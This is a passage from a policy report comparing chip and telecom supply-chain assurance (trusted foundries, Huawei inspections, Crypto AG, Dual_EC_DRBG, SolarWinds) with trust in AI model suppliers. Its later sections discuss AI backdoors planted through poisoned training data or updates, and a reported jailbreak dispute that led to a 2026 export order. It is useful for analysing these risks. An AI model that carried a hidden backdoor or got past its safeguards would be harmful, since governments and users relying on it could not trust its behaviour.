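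The most thorough public assessment of this gap is *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led a panel of 27 experts that Congress had asked for. The panel found that the trusted foundry system "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice protects a chip's integrity. They thought it reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not subverted production, but impossible to prove.

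The panel also thought DOD had focused its past security efforts on the wrong part of the process, when a foundry makes the masks and wafers. It rated the risk of tampering at that stage as medium-low, because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to change anything without being noticed. It rated the risk as high during design, packaging, testing of the finished chip, and configuration.

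### Losing the most advanced chips

By August 2014 DOD had accredited 64 suppliers, but GAO found that only IBM offered the leading-edge technology the department needed. The National Academies later counted 72 accredited suppliers, 22 of which could provide full foundry services. Yet Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the government still used a single plant for its classified chips. That plant could not make features smaller than 32 nanometres. Chipmakers label each generation of technology with a number of nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser and usually faster chips.

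DOD could do little to keep IBM in the business. GAO put the cost of leading-edge plants at up to several billion dollars a year, so the programme's roughly $41 million was about 1% of what one plant might need. Manufacturers wanted huge orders for consumer electronics, while DOD needed small numbers of unusual chips, sometimes in old technologies that nobody else was buying. GAO concluded that DOD's requirements had very little influence on the market. The economics were so poor that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its chip-making business.

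IBM announced the sale of its trusted foundry to GlobalFoundries in October 2014 and completed it in July 2015. GlobalFoundries was based in the US, but its main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates. The US committee that screens foreign investments approved the sale, and DOD moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary, with the option to renew it annually until 2023. DOD kept using the foundry under its foreign owner, relying on clearances and oversight at the site. GSA's AI clause later made a similar change, from a test of where a model was made to a test of who controls it.

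Officials should have been prepared for the sale. GAO blamed DOD for relying on one source without developing alternatives, and noted that the Defense Science Board had called the supply problem urgent a decade earlier. Marie Mak, the GAO official responsible for the subject, told Congress that there were "no near-term alternatives" to IBM's former services (McCormack 2016).

In 2018 GlobalFoundries made a commercial decision to stop pursuing chips below 12 nanometres. DOD lost its route to the most advanced technology without any foreign government interfering, because its contract gave it no way to get chips that the company did not make. Even the 12-nanometre process was slow to reach DOD's most sensitive programmes, because DMEA accredited it only in March 2023. Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced.

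DOD officials also came to think that the vetting rules were part of the problem. They told the department's inspector general that leading plants need engineers so specialised that they have to recruit them from all over the world, and that a plant meeting the trusted foundry requirements could not succeed commercially. None of the most advanced plants was accredited. The National Academies have since observed that leading chip companies do not seek defence business and sometimes avoid it.

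For example, a project to build new military GPS receivers that were small and used little power found no accredited source with suitable technology, and officials refused its requests for an exemption. Its engineers then worked out how to use a commercial foundry safely, partly by programming in the military functions after the chip was manufactured, so that the foundry would never see the sensitive part of the design. Senior officials accepted the plan as a pilot, and in 2019 the State Department clarified that export controls on military items did not cover chips without those functions. The project took more than two years to get access to the technology.

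### Measuring risk instead of trusting the maker

In May 2020 the official in charge of modernising DOD's technology told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. DOD would now assume that nothing it bought was safe and would check everything before using it. It called its new method quantifiable assurance. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) sets out its three parts:

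- **Risk analysis.** Engineers estimate the threats to a particular chip and how well possible countermeasures would work against them.
- **Risk plan.** The programme buying the chip chooses which countermeasures to apply, and justifies accepting whatever risk is left.
- **Evaluation.** Specialists check that the analysis and the plan are complete and correct.

Much of the evidence comes from records that chipmakers already keep for quality control. If a batch of wafers sits in the factory for longer than expected, someone may have had a chance to tamper with it, and if the factory makes more chips than the customer ordered, someone may be keeping the extras. Coleman's panel said that the trusted foundry rests on "trusting humans" and quantifiable assurance on "trusting data". This slightly overstates the difference, because the factory produces the data, and a buyer still needs some reason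 to believe that its staff have not falsified it.

The inspector general found that the transition was going slowly. DOD missed Congress's deadline of 1 January 2021 for new supply-chain security standards. Officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and a late start in July 2020. They had wanted the NSA to help lead the work and analyse the threats, but the NSA declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time. Money was less of an obstacle, since the president's budget for fiscal year 2022 requested $243 million for secure design and for developing the method. The DOD laboratories that would help with the checking were short of capacity, and under their operating rules the department's director for microelectronics could not decide which programmes they should help first.

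The Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering objected to the report in April 2022. He argued that DOD could not plan a transition until someone had proved that the new method gave enough protection, and that its effects on cost, schedule and performance were still unknown. He also said the report mischaracterised the effectiveness of the trusted foundry model. The inspector general's office replied that it had not judged the effectiveness of either model. It added that papers from his own organisation had described the trusted foundry protocols as outdated and said that DOD was phasing them out. In other comments, that organisation denied that the new method was meant to replace accreditation.

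His demand for proof was reasonable, since weapons depend on these chips, but it was one-sided. A congressional committee noted that he wanted protection "equal to or greater than" that of the trusted foundry, and worried that this would be "an insurmountable hurdle" because it is hard to prove that any security model works. DOD had no such proof for the trusted foundry either, and the foundry kept its place partly because it was already in use.

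### Using both methods

Coleman's panel, which reported in August 2023, recommended making both methods available to programmes that needed them: the trusted foundry to keep classified designs secret, and quantifiable assurance to detect tampering. It also wanted DOD to buy from several suppliers, including some in Europe, Japan and Taiwan. Several panel members worked for companies such as Intel, Qualcomm and IBM, which might gain from more commercial buying, but others came from the NSA, the military laboratories and universities. The panel reached its findings by consensus.

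The panel had criticisms of the new method. It called the name a misnomer, because assurance can't be quantified, although people can evaluate evidence for it. The main pilot produced three chips, which BAE and Raytheon designed and Intel and GlobalFoundries manufactured. The companies were recording nearly all the data DOD wanted, but they delivered it in different formats, and licensing restrictions made sharing difficult. Reviewers struggled with the volume and treated every threat as equally likely and equally harmful, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to rank risks. The pilot did find vulnerabilities that people had missed, so the checking had some value even at this stage.

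Both methods also left out ordinary commercial chips, which make up the great majority of the chips in DOD's systems. The panel found that DOD's work on quantifiable assurance did not cover them. Even a perfect trusted foundry would have protected only a small share of the department's chips, though probably some of the most important.

DOD has since combined the two approaches. In September 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract for securely made American chips at 12 nanometres and larger. It also still wanted a domestic supplier of the most advanced chips, and in 2024 it awarded Intel $3 billion for a programme called Secure Enclave to provide them. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making. The award was around 70 times what the trusted foundry programme spent in 2007, before allowing for inflation.

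The purchasing rules changed more gradually. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions* (2012) required that custom chips for sensitive military systems come from accredited suppliers. In February 2024, the department's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) kept that requirement but let the head of a military service or defence agency approve another supplier, after considering the risks, when no trusted one was available. A buyer in the GPS project's position would now have a recognised way to request an exception.

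The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), in force since June 2025, lists three ways to obtain a chip: through an accredited supplier, through "evidence-based assurance" (a reasoned case supported by data), or through risk-based methods that the head of the service or agency approves. Using an accredited supplier also counts as evidence in an evidence-based case, alongside test results and the chip's security features. Accredited suppliers still come first for custom chips when they are available. The chip-design company Rambus says newer NSA guidance also puts them first and requires a waiver to use anyone else.

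### Whether it stopped any sabotage

The public assessments don't settle whether the programme prevented sabotage or missed it. Neither the inspector general's report nor Coleman's review describes a case of either, but the inspector general's office redacted parts of its report, and Coleman's panel received classified briefings, including one from the NSA. Intelligence agencies would also have good reasons to keep quiet about any sabotage they found.

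A lack of reported sabotage would be weak evidence that the programme prevented it. Clearances and inspections could have deterred saboteurs, nobody might have tried, or somebody could have succeeded without the conditions that activate the tampering ever occurring. The programme could not easily tell which, because it did not systematically check finished chips for tampering. Even thorough checks would have had to cover many designs. If engineers had taken apart examples of 150 designs and found nothing, they could have said with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2% of similar designs contained tampering, which is not very reassuring for chips in a nuclear command system.

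DOD could have learned more by attacking its own defences. In 2005 the Defense Science Board task force proposed an annual competition in which teams would try out techniques for protecting chips, to estimate how well they worked. If testers had also slipped a known number of altered designs into accredited plants, DOD could have counted how many were caught. In 2007 DOD's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called TRUST in Integrated Circuits and paid the University of Southern California to make test articles for it. But that programme studied how to detect altered chips, so it couldn't show how much protection accreditation added.

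The programme's clearest achievements are therefore secrecy and, while IBM stayed in the business, access. Coleman's panel also credited it with showing that a company can accept outside scrutiny and still run a factory, because independent assessors had worked alongside a commercial manufacturer for years. The panel wanted similar assessors for its other methods.

### Where AI models differ from chips

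Some of these problems would be similar with AI. A government that vets a developer's staff and buildings learns more about who could leak its secrets than about whether the model has hidden behaviour. The government could also guard the wrong stage, because a saboteur might corrupt the training data long before the data reaches a secure data centre. And the cost of frontier models could cause a national developer to fall behind the leaders, as the cost of chip plants did to IBM and GlobalFoundries.

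A ministry could also follow the GPS project's approach by taking a general-purpose commercial model and adding its classified data on its own machines. This would keep its secrets from the developer but, as with any downloaded model, would not remove a backdoor.

The most obvious difference between chips and AI models is that models can be copied. A foundry has to manufacture every chip, so a buyer depends on it for each new batch, and a saboteur could alter one batch and leave the rest alone. Once a government has a model's parameters, it can make as many copies as it likes and use a digital fingerprint to confirm that they are identical to the one it tested. If the developer then closes or changes owner, the government still has a working model, although an ageing one. However, a backdoor in the original will be in every copy.

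Developers also replace their leading AI models within months, whereas a military chip may stay in service for decades, which gives engineers time to study it. A two-year effort like the GPS project's would be useless for a model that was out of date before officials approved it. This weakens the case for slow accreditation of individual products but strengthens the case for vetting their makers. Test results apply only to the version tested, while a company's staff, premises and security procedures may stay much the same from one model to the next.

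Inspecting a chip is difficult, but engineers can compare the finished chip with a design that shows where each circuit should be. A model's parameters come from training, so testers have no such design to compare them with. However, a tester with a copy of a model can easily try millions of inputs and repeat any experiment exactly. Records of how a developer trained the model could serve the same purpose as factory data in quantifiable assurance if developers were willing to share them, but the chip pilot suggests that they might resist.

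DOD also had only one American source of leading-edge custom chips, whereas several American companies now make very capable AI models and want the government's business. If one of them is sold or falls behind, the government can turn to another. Most other countries have at most one or two developers that could serve as a national supplier, so their position is much closer to DOD's in 2014. A ministry that bought only from such a company would depend on its owners staying willing to fund the next generation of models.

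## Inspecting foreign suppliers and trusting home ones: four cases

DOD accredited chip makers partly because finished chips were hard to check. Britain did nearly the opposite with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, buying from a supplier it considered high-risk and inspecting the products closely. In the other three cases, buyers relied on makers they had reason to trust: a Swiss cipher-machine company, the US body that sets encryption standards, and a software company in Texas. Intelligence services exploited that trust in two of these cases and probably the third.

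### Britain's inspectors inside Huawei

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed their work. They examined equipment that British telecoms operators used or planned to use, and Huawei gave them its source code. An oversight board, set up in 2014 and led by the head of the NCSC, included officials, operators and Huawei executives. It hired Ernst & Young every year to audit HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

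The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board gave only limited assurance, and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) repeated that judgement. During 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors that an outsider could reach over a public connection. The centre had already reported some of them in earlier versions. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but it warned that a range of attackers could exploit them.

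The inspectors also couldn't be sure that they were reading the right code. The equipment runs a binary, a machine-readable file built from source code. Unless someone can show that the binary came from the source code they inspected, inspectors learn little about the product from finding no problems in that code. The centre therefore tried to build Huawei's products itself and compare the results with what the company shipped.

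This worked badly. Huawei supplied four pilot products. The centre could repeat the build of one, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. Huawei's build machines contained code left over from earlier jobs. Some of its tools were out of date, and some could produce different results from the same input. The centre and the NCSC agreed that re-engineering the build process from scratch would be better than continuing to try to match its results. The board pointed out that even a perfect match would not show that the code was well written or secure.

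Huawei made progress in 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the company provided eight product builds that inspectors could link to their source code and fixed every vulnerability the centre reported. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

Huawei (2019) announced that the 2019 report had confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The inspectors had found none, but they couldn't have confirmed that there were none, because they could not match the code they had read to the equipment in use. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* suggests that Britain may have examined Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's, so it is hard to tell how unusual Huawei's defects were. The board was judging only the equipment, and IT World Canada noted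 that it did not consider whether Chinese law could force the company to help the intelligence services.

The inspections were still useful. The board could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects in existing equipment fairly well understood, and in an emergency the NCSC could have told Huawei what to repair. This knowledge did not cover products the centre had not yet examined.

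### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government decided it could manage the risk by keeping high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limiting them to 35% of the access network, which connects phones and other devices. In May the US extended its sanctions to chips that Huawei had designed and other companies made with American technology, even outside the US.

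The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips or recreate much of the chip industry's technology without American tools, which would normally take decades. The inspection centre would then have to assess equipment made with untested tools, and it could not recruit enough specialists for this. The centre also belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which the US had blacklisted, so the sanctions might have barred Huawei from sending it products to inspect. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that November.

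On 14 July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the decision to the new sanctions, which made it impossible to keep guaranteeing the equipment's security. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, describes the government as giving in to pressure from the US and from many Conservative MPs. Both accounts can be true, since American pressure included the sanctions, and neither depends on the inspectors having found a backdoor. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later noted that no annual report of the inspectors' findings had appeared since 2021.

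### Crypto AG and the value of a neutral address

Crypto AG, a company near Zug in Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, whose governments used them to protect the messages of diplomats, soldiers and spies. Its Swiss address helped it sell them. Foreign customers associate Swiss companies with the country's neutrality, which makes such companies attractive cover for foreign intelligence services, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence.

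*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a classified CIA history to show how the CIA and West Germany's BND agreed in 1970 to buy Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. American and German codebreakers then had the company build weakened encryption into its machines. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines.

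The codebreakers expected customers to test the machines, so they wanted flaws that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that would look like ordinary mistakes if anyone found them. When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its machines had compromised its messages during the Falklands War, the company's scientific adviser blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Such disguised flaws are a problem for any inspection like Britain's, because someone who finds hundreds of careless errors can't easily tell whether one of them was deliberate.

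Crypto AG's own engineers came closest to finding out. Two of them worked out that they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read the messages. The company had put the algorithm into 50 machines before executives noticed, and they sold those machines to banks to keep them away from governments.

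In 1977 the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had it weaken the machines for export. In 1982 a Swiss army signals office obtained a suspect machine from a neighbouring country. Its circuits did not match the user documentation, but after a year the office could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The police investigated the company again in 1994, interviewing more than 20 people, but never established who owned it. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 and did not tell the political leadership. A foreign-control test would have been little use here, because the government with legal authority over the company could not trace its owners through an ordinary investigation.

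The Soviet Union and China suspected that Crypto AG had ties to the West, so they never bought from it. This protected them from flaws that testing might well have missed, which is good evidence for part of the home-supplier view. GPDel went further and concluded that Switzerland needs a domestic encryption industry that is demonstrably in Swiss hands. It had found that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could check their equipment and even influence its design.

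The rest of GPDel's evidence supports this conclusion less well. Another Swiss company sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. Switzerland was also an unusual customer of Crypto AG, because its intelligence service eventually exploited the weak machines with American consent. The case better supports GPDel's view that the government must be able to assess encryption for itself, since a government with that ability is better protected whether its supplier is Swiss or foreign.

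### A US standard with a possible backdoor

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the secret keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four methods of generating them. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was slow and relied on two fixed values, printed in the standard, whose origin nobody had explained.

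In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, used only the published standard to show that the generator's design allowed a backdoor through these two values. Whoever chose the values could have kept a secret number connecting one to the other. Anyone with that number and about 32 bytes of the generator's output could try some 65,000 possibilities, recover its internal state and predict everything it would produce next. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of keeping such a number, and they had no practical way to find out.

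NIST kept the method for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers that had documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and linked this effort to Dual_EC_DRBG. That month, NIST advised against using the method, and in 2015 it removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the final revised standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the American security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's work in 2014 told it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. GPDel later reached a similar conclusion about Swiss expertise.

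The American networking company Juniper used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypted traffic between offices. Juniper had replaced one of the standard's two values with its own. In 2012 an intruder changed that value in Juniper's code, which would have let anyone who knew the matching secret number decrypt customers' traffic. More than three years later, in December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found the unauthorised code in an internal review.

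Stephen Checkoway and other academic researchers then analyzed the software and found that Juniper's design was supposed to run the output of Dual_EC_DRBG through a second generator. That would have made the weakness harmless, but a programming error caused the software to skip the step. The intruder had to change little more than one value. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that people involved in Juniper's investigation attributed the change to hackers working for the Chinese government. If they were right, a foreign service had taken over a weakness that the buyer's own government had introduced into a domestic company's product.

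### SolarWinds and the genuine update

SolarWinds, based in Austin, sold Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their computer networks. Orion needed wide access to those networks to work, and US agencies used it extensively. As an American company, SolarWinds would easily have passed a nationality test.

By 2019 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had got into SolarWinds' systems. The intruders installed a program that waited for the company to build a new version of its Orion software, briefly swapped in an altered file, and then restored the original. They left the company's stored source code alone. SolarWinds digitally signed the update and sent it out between March and June 2020. Customers' computers checked the signature, which was genuine because the update had come from SolarWinds.

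Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered update. The hidden code stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, who ignored most of the organisations they could have entered. The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, and about 100 companies. These made up less than 1% of those that had installed the update. Most customers who examined their own systems would therefore have seen the program doing its job and little else.

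The government's intrusion detection system missed the attack because it looked mainly for known threats. FireEye, an American security company, discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. Its staff had noticed a new phone registered to an employee's account, and the employee told them it wasn't his.

An inspector who read SolarWinds' stored source code would have missed the altered file too. But someone who rebuilt Orion from that code on separate machines and compared the result with the official update could have found it, provided the build process gave consistent results. Britain was demanding this check of Huawei at the time, but nobody appears to have demanded it of SolarWinds. The check would be much harder for an AI buyer. The nearest equivalent would be to retrain a model from its declared data and code and compare the parameters, which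 would be very expensive for a large model and would rarely give an exact match.

### The evidence behind the Kaspersky and Huawei bans

The US has excluded some foreign suppliers altogether. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Moscow company best known for antivirus software, and Congress put a ban into law that December. The department cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, Russian laws that could compel the company to help, and antivirus software's deep access to a computer's files. This evidence suggested that Kaspersky could tamper with its products and that Russia could pressure it to, but the department did not publish proof that it had done so. A federal appeals court upheld the measures in 2018 as a way to prevent harm.

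Press reports in October 2017 said that Russian hackers had obtained secret NSA files through Kaspersky software on a contractor's home computer, and that Israeli spies had watched it happen. Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had flagged NSA hacking tools as malicious and copied them, but said the company had deleted the copies and given them to nobody. It later offered to let outsiders review its source code and moved some of its data processing to Switzerland. The US Commerce Department did not think such measures were enough, and in June 2024 it banned Kaspersky from selling its software to American customers.

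This was a reasonable basis for banning antivirus software. The program can read almost everything on a machine, and its maker updates it constantly, so inspectors who approve one version learn little about the next. The case for a ban would be weaker for a product that the buyer can isolate and keep from updating.

The public American evidence against Huawei was mostly about the company rather than its equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee recommended keeping the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of sensitive government systems. It relied largely on their incomplete answers about their ownership and links to the Chinese state, along with a classified annex, and did not attempt a full technical review of their products. A 2018 law then barred federal agencies from buying their equipment. The Commerce Department blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, citing alleged violations of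 sanctions on Iran. In early 2020, US officials told reporters that Huawei could secretly reach mobile networks through the access points meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials did not publish their evidence.

The British inspectors published detailed evidence of Huawei's bad engineering, while the US government relied mostly on what China could make the company do. Neither government could have resolved its concern with the other's evidence, because Huawei would still have been subject to Chinese law if its code had been better, and an American ban did not repair the equipment already in British networks.

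Excluding foreign suppliers would not have prevented the Juniper or SolarWinds intrusions, since both companies were American, and it would have ruled out Crypto AG only if the buyer had treated Switzerland as foreign. A buyer that drops a risky supplier still has to rely on whoever replaces it. Buyers who rely on signatures and approved standards also have to trust the process behind them. The signature on an Orion update could be trusted only if SolarWinds's build machines were secure, and the value of NIST's approval of Dual_EC_DRBG depended on the quality of the NSA's advice.

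Four kinds of checks exposed problems: paid inspectors read source code, two cryptographers studied a published standard, Juniper reviewed its own software, and someone asked about an unfamiliar phone. In each case, people examined the product or its effects instead of relying on the maker's reputation. Most of them had access that ordinary customers lack, and the Huawei inspections required an agreement with the supplier, permanent staff and years of work.

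## Who can alter a government's model or switch it off

A government can lose control of an AI model in two ways. Somebody can change what the model does or stop it from working. These take different kinds of access, so a stranger who plants text on public websites might alter a model but can't turn it off, while an official who signs an export order can turn one off within hours but would find it much harder to alter it in secret. Buying domestic models prevents some of these kinds of interference but not others. Two disputes in 2026, both involving the American developer Anthropic, also showed how much power a state has over the models its own companies make.

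### Who could interfere, and how

| Who | Access they need | What a preference for domestic models does |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government | Legal power over the developer or its cloud host, or a covert way in, such as a recruited employee | Removes the legal power if no foreign state can compel any firm in the supply chain; leaves the covert route unchanged |
| The vendor | Control of training and updates, and of the servers if it runs the model itself | Moves this power to a domestic firm, which the state can inspect and punish |
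| The buyer's own government | Laws, licences, funding or contracts that put pressure on the vendor | Increases this power, because a domestic vendor is easier to compel |
| An insider | A job or an account at the developer, the host or the agency using the model | Moves the access to domestic workplaces, where vetting is easier |
| An outsider | A way to get material into the training data or to break into the update process | Leaves it unchanged |

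A preference for domestic models can completely remove only one of these risks, a foreign government's legal power, and only if every firm that can reach the model is domestic. If a ministry in Berlin runs a German model in an American company's data centre, the US government can still order that company to stop hosting it.

A domestic vendor has the same technical control over its model as a foreign vendor does. Either one chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse and sends out the updates.

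The list includes the buyer's own government because different parts of a government have different aims. A trade ministry can cut off a model that a public hospital relies on, and a ruling party might press a vendor to change the answers that a broadcasting regulator gets. A foreign vendor can sometimes refuse such demands, but a national supplier that depends on state money would struggle to.

Insiders and outsiders can tamper with a model without any government's help. Background checks reduce the risk from employees but don't cover the strangers whose writing ends up in the training data, and developers in every country collect much of that data from the same public internet. A saboteur could also sabotage a model through its updates, as Russian intelligence did with SolarWinds software.

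### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest and most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US, could use either model anywhere in the world. Fable, which HSF Kramer explains is essentially Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, had been available for only a few days.

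HSF Kramer says the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute. The last reply came at 9:58 pm Eastern time, and a minute later he got an error message recommending an older Anthropic model, which the order did not cover.

The two sides gave very different reasons for what had happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's account, which came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In that account, a partner that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

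Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the facts "murky" because neither the letter nor its legal basis was public when he wrote.

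Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited the department's powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require licences where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

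Rozenshtein had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, but he still found the legal framework plausible on its face. He thought export law fitted a model's weights best. But when customers use a model over the internet, its weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers and hardly anyone else. Some of those researchers might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

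The Commerce Department could do all this alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Access returned in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. According to the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement altogether in another letter on 30 June, as Cybersecurity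 News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and wider access returned on 1 July. He said in the second letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, as quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

For a government outside the US, the way access returned may matter more than the shutdown. Americans and foreign customers were both without the models on 12 June, but two weeks later a group of American organisations had Mythos back and most foreign customers did not. This weakens Leicht's earlier argument that the case was a distraction because Americans had lost the models too. The dispute also gave the US government some say over how Anthropic would release and secure models that other countries use. The government negotiated this openly, so it was not like a backdoor,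 but foreign customers had no part in the negotiation.

CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, points out that the order came without warning or a transition period and hurt people who were using the models to defend networks. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* calls doubts about American companies as suppliers "justified". The order is good evidence that an exporting government can and will interrupt a model that allies use. It is weaker evidence that the US would deliberately target an ally, because the stated worry was about hackers and the interruption lasted less than three weeks.

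A preference for domestic models would have protected a foreign ministry from this order if an adequate domestic model had been available. American customers lost access to the models even though they had bought domestically.

### How the Pentagon came to treat an American company as a risk

The Department of Defense (DOD) had been in dispute with Anthropic for months before the June order. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and from March 2025 DOD used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. DOD gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

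In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

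On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later DOD's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed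 DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

The government argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never asked for one. Officials also raised the risk of sabotage, arguing that a company so publicly hostile to the department's views could not be trusted with "the integrity of its models". Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, that its limits reflected what the technology could safely do, and that it would help DOD move to another vendor.

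The argument about authority gives DOD a good reason to buy from another vendor, and nobody in court disputed that it could do so. The sabotage argument is harder to assess. Officials first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already running on DOD's systems, but they later backed away from that claim. The company could not see how DOD was using Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce its restrictions, which existed only in the contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings people can't read.

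This left only trust in the maker to set Anthropic apart, and the home-supplier view relies on a similar argument. A developer could hide something in the next version before delivering it, and inspecting the buyer's servers wouldn't prevent that. But the evidence about Anthropic's people was mixed at best. Before March 2026, DOD had vetted the company and found no supply-chain risk. A supplier that argues openly over contract terms shows its customer where they disagree, which a saboteur would have good reason to avoid. Accepting every term also doesn't rule out a saboteur on the supplier's staff.

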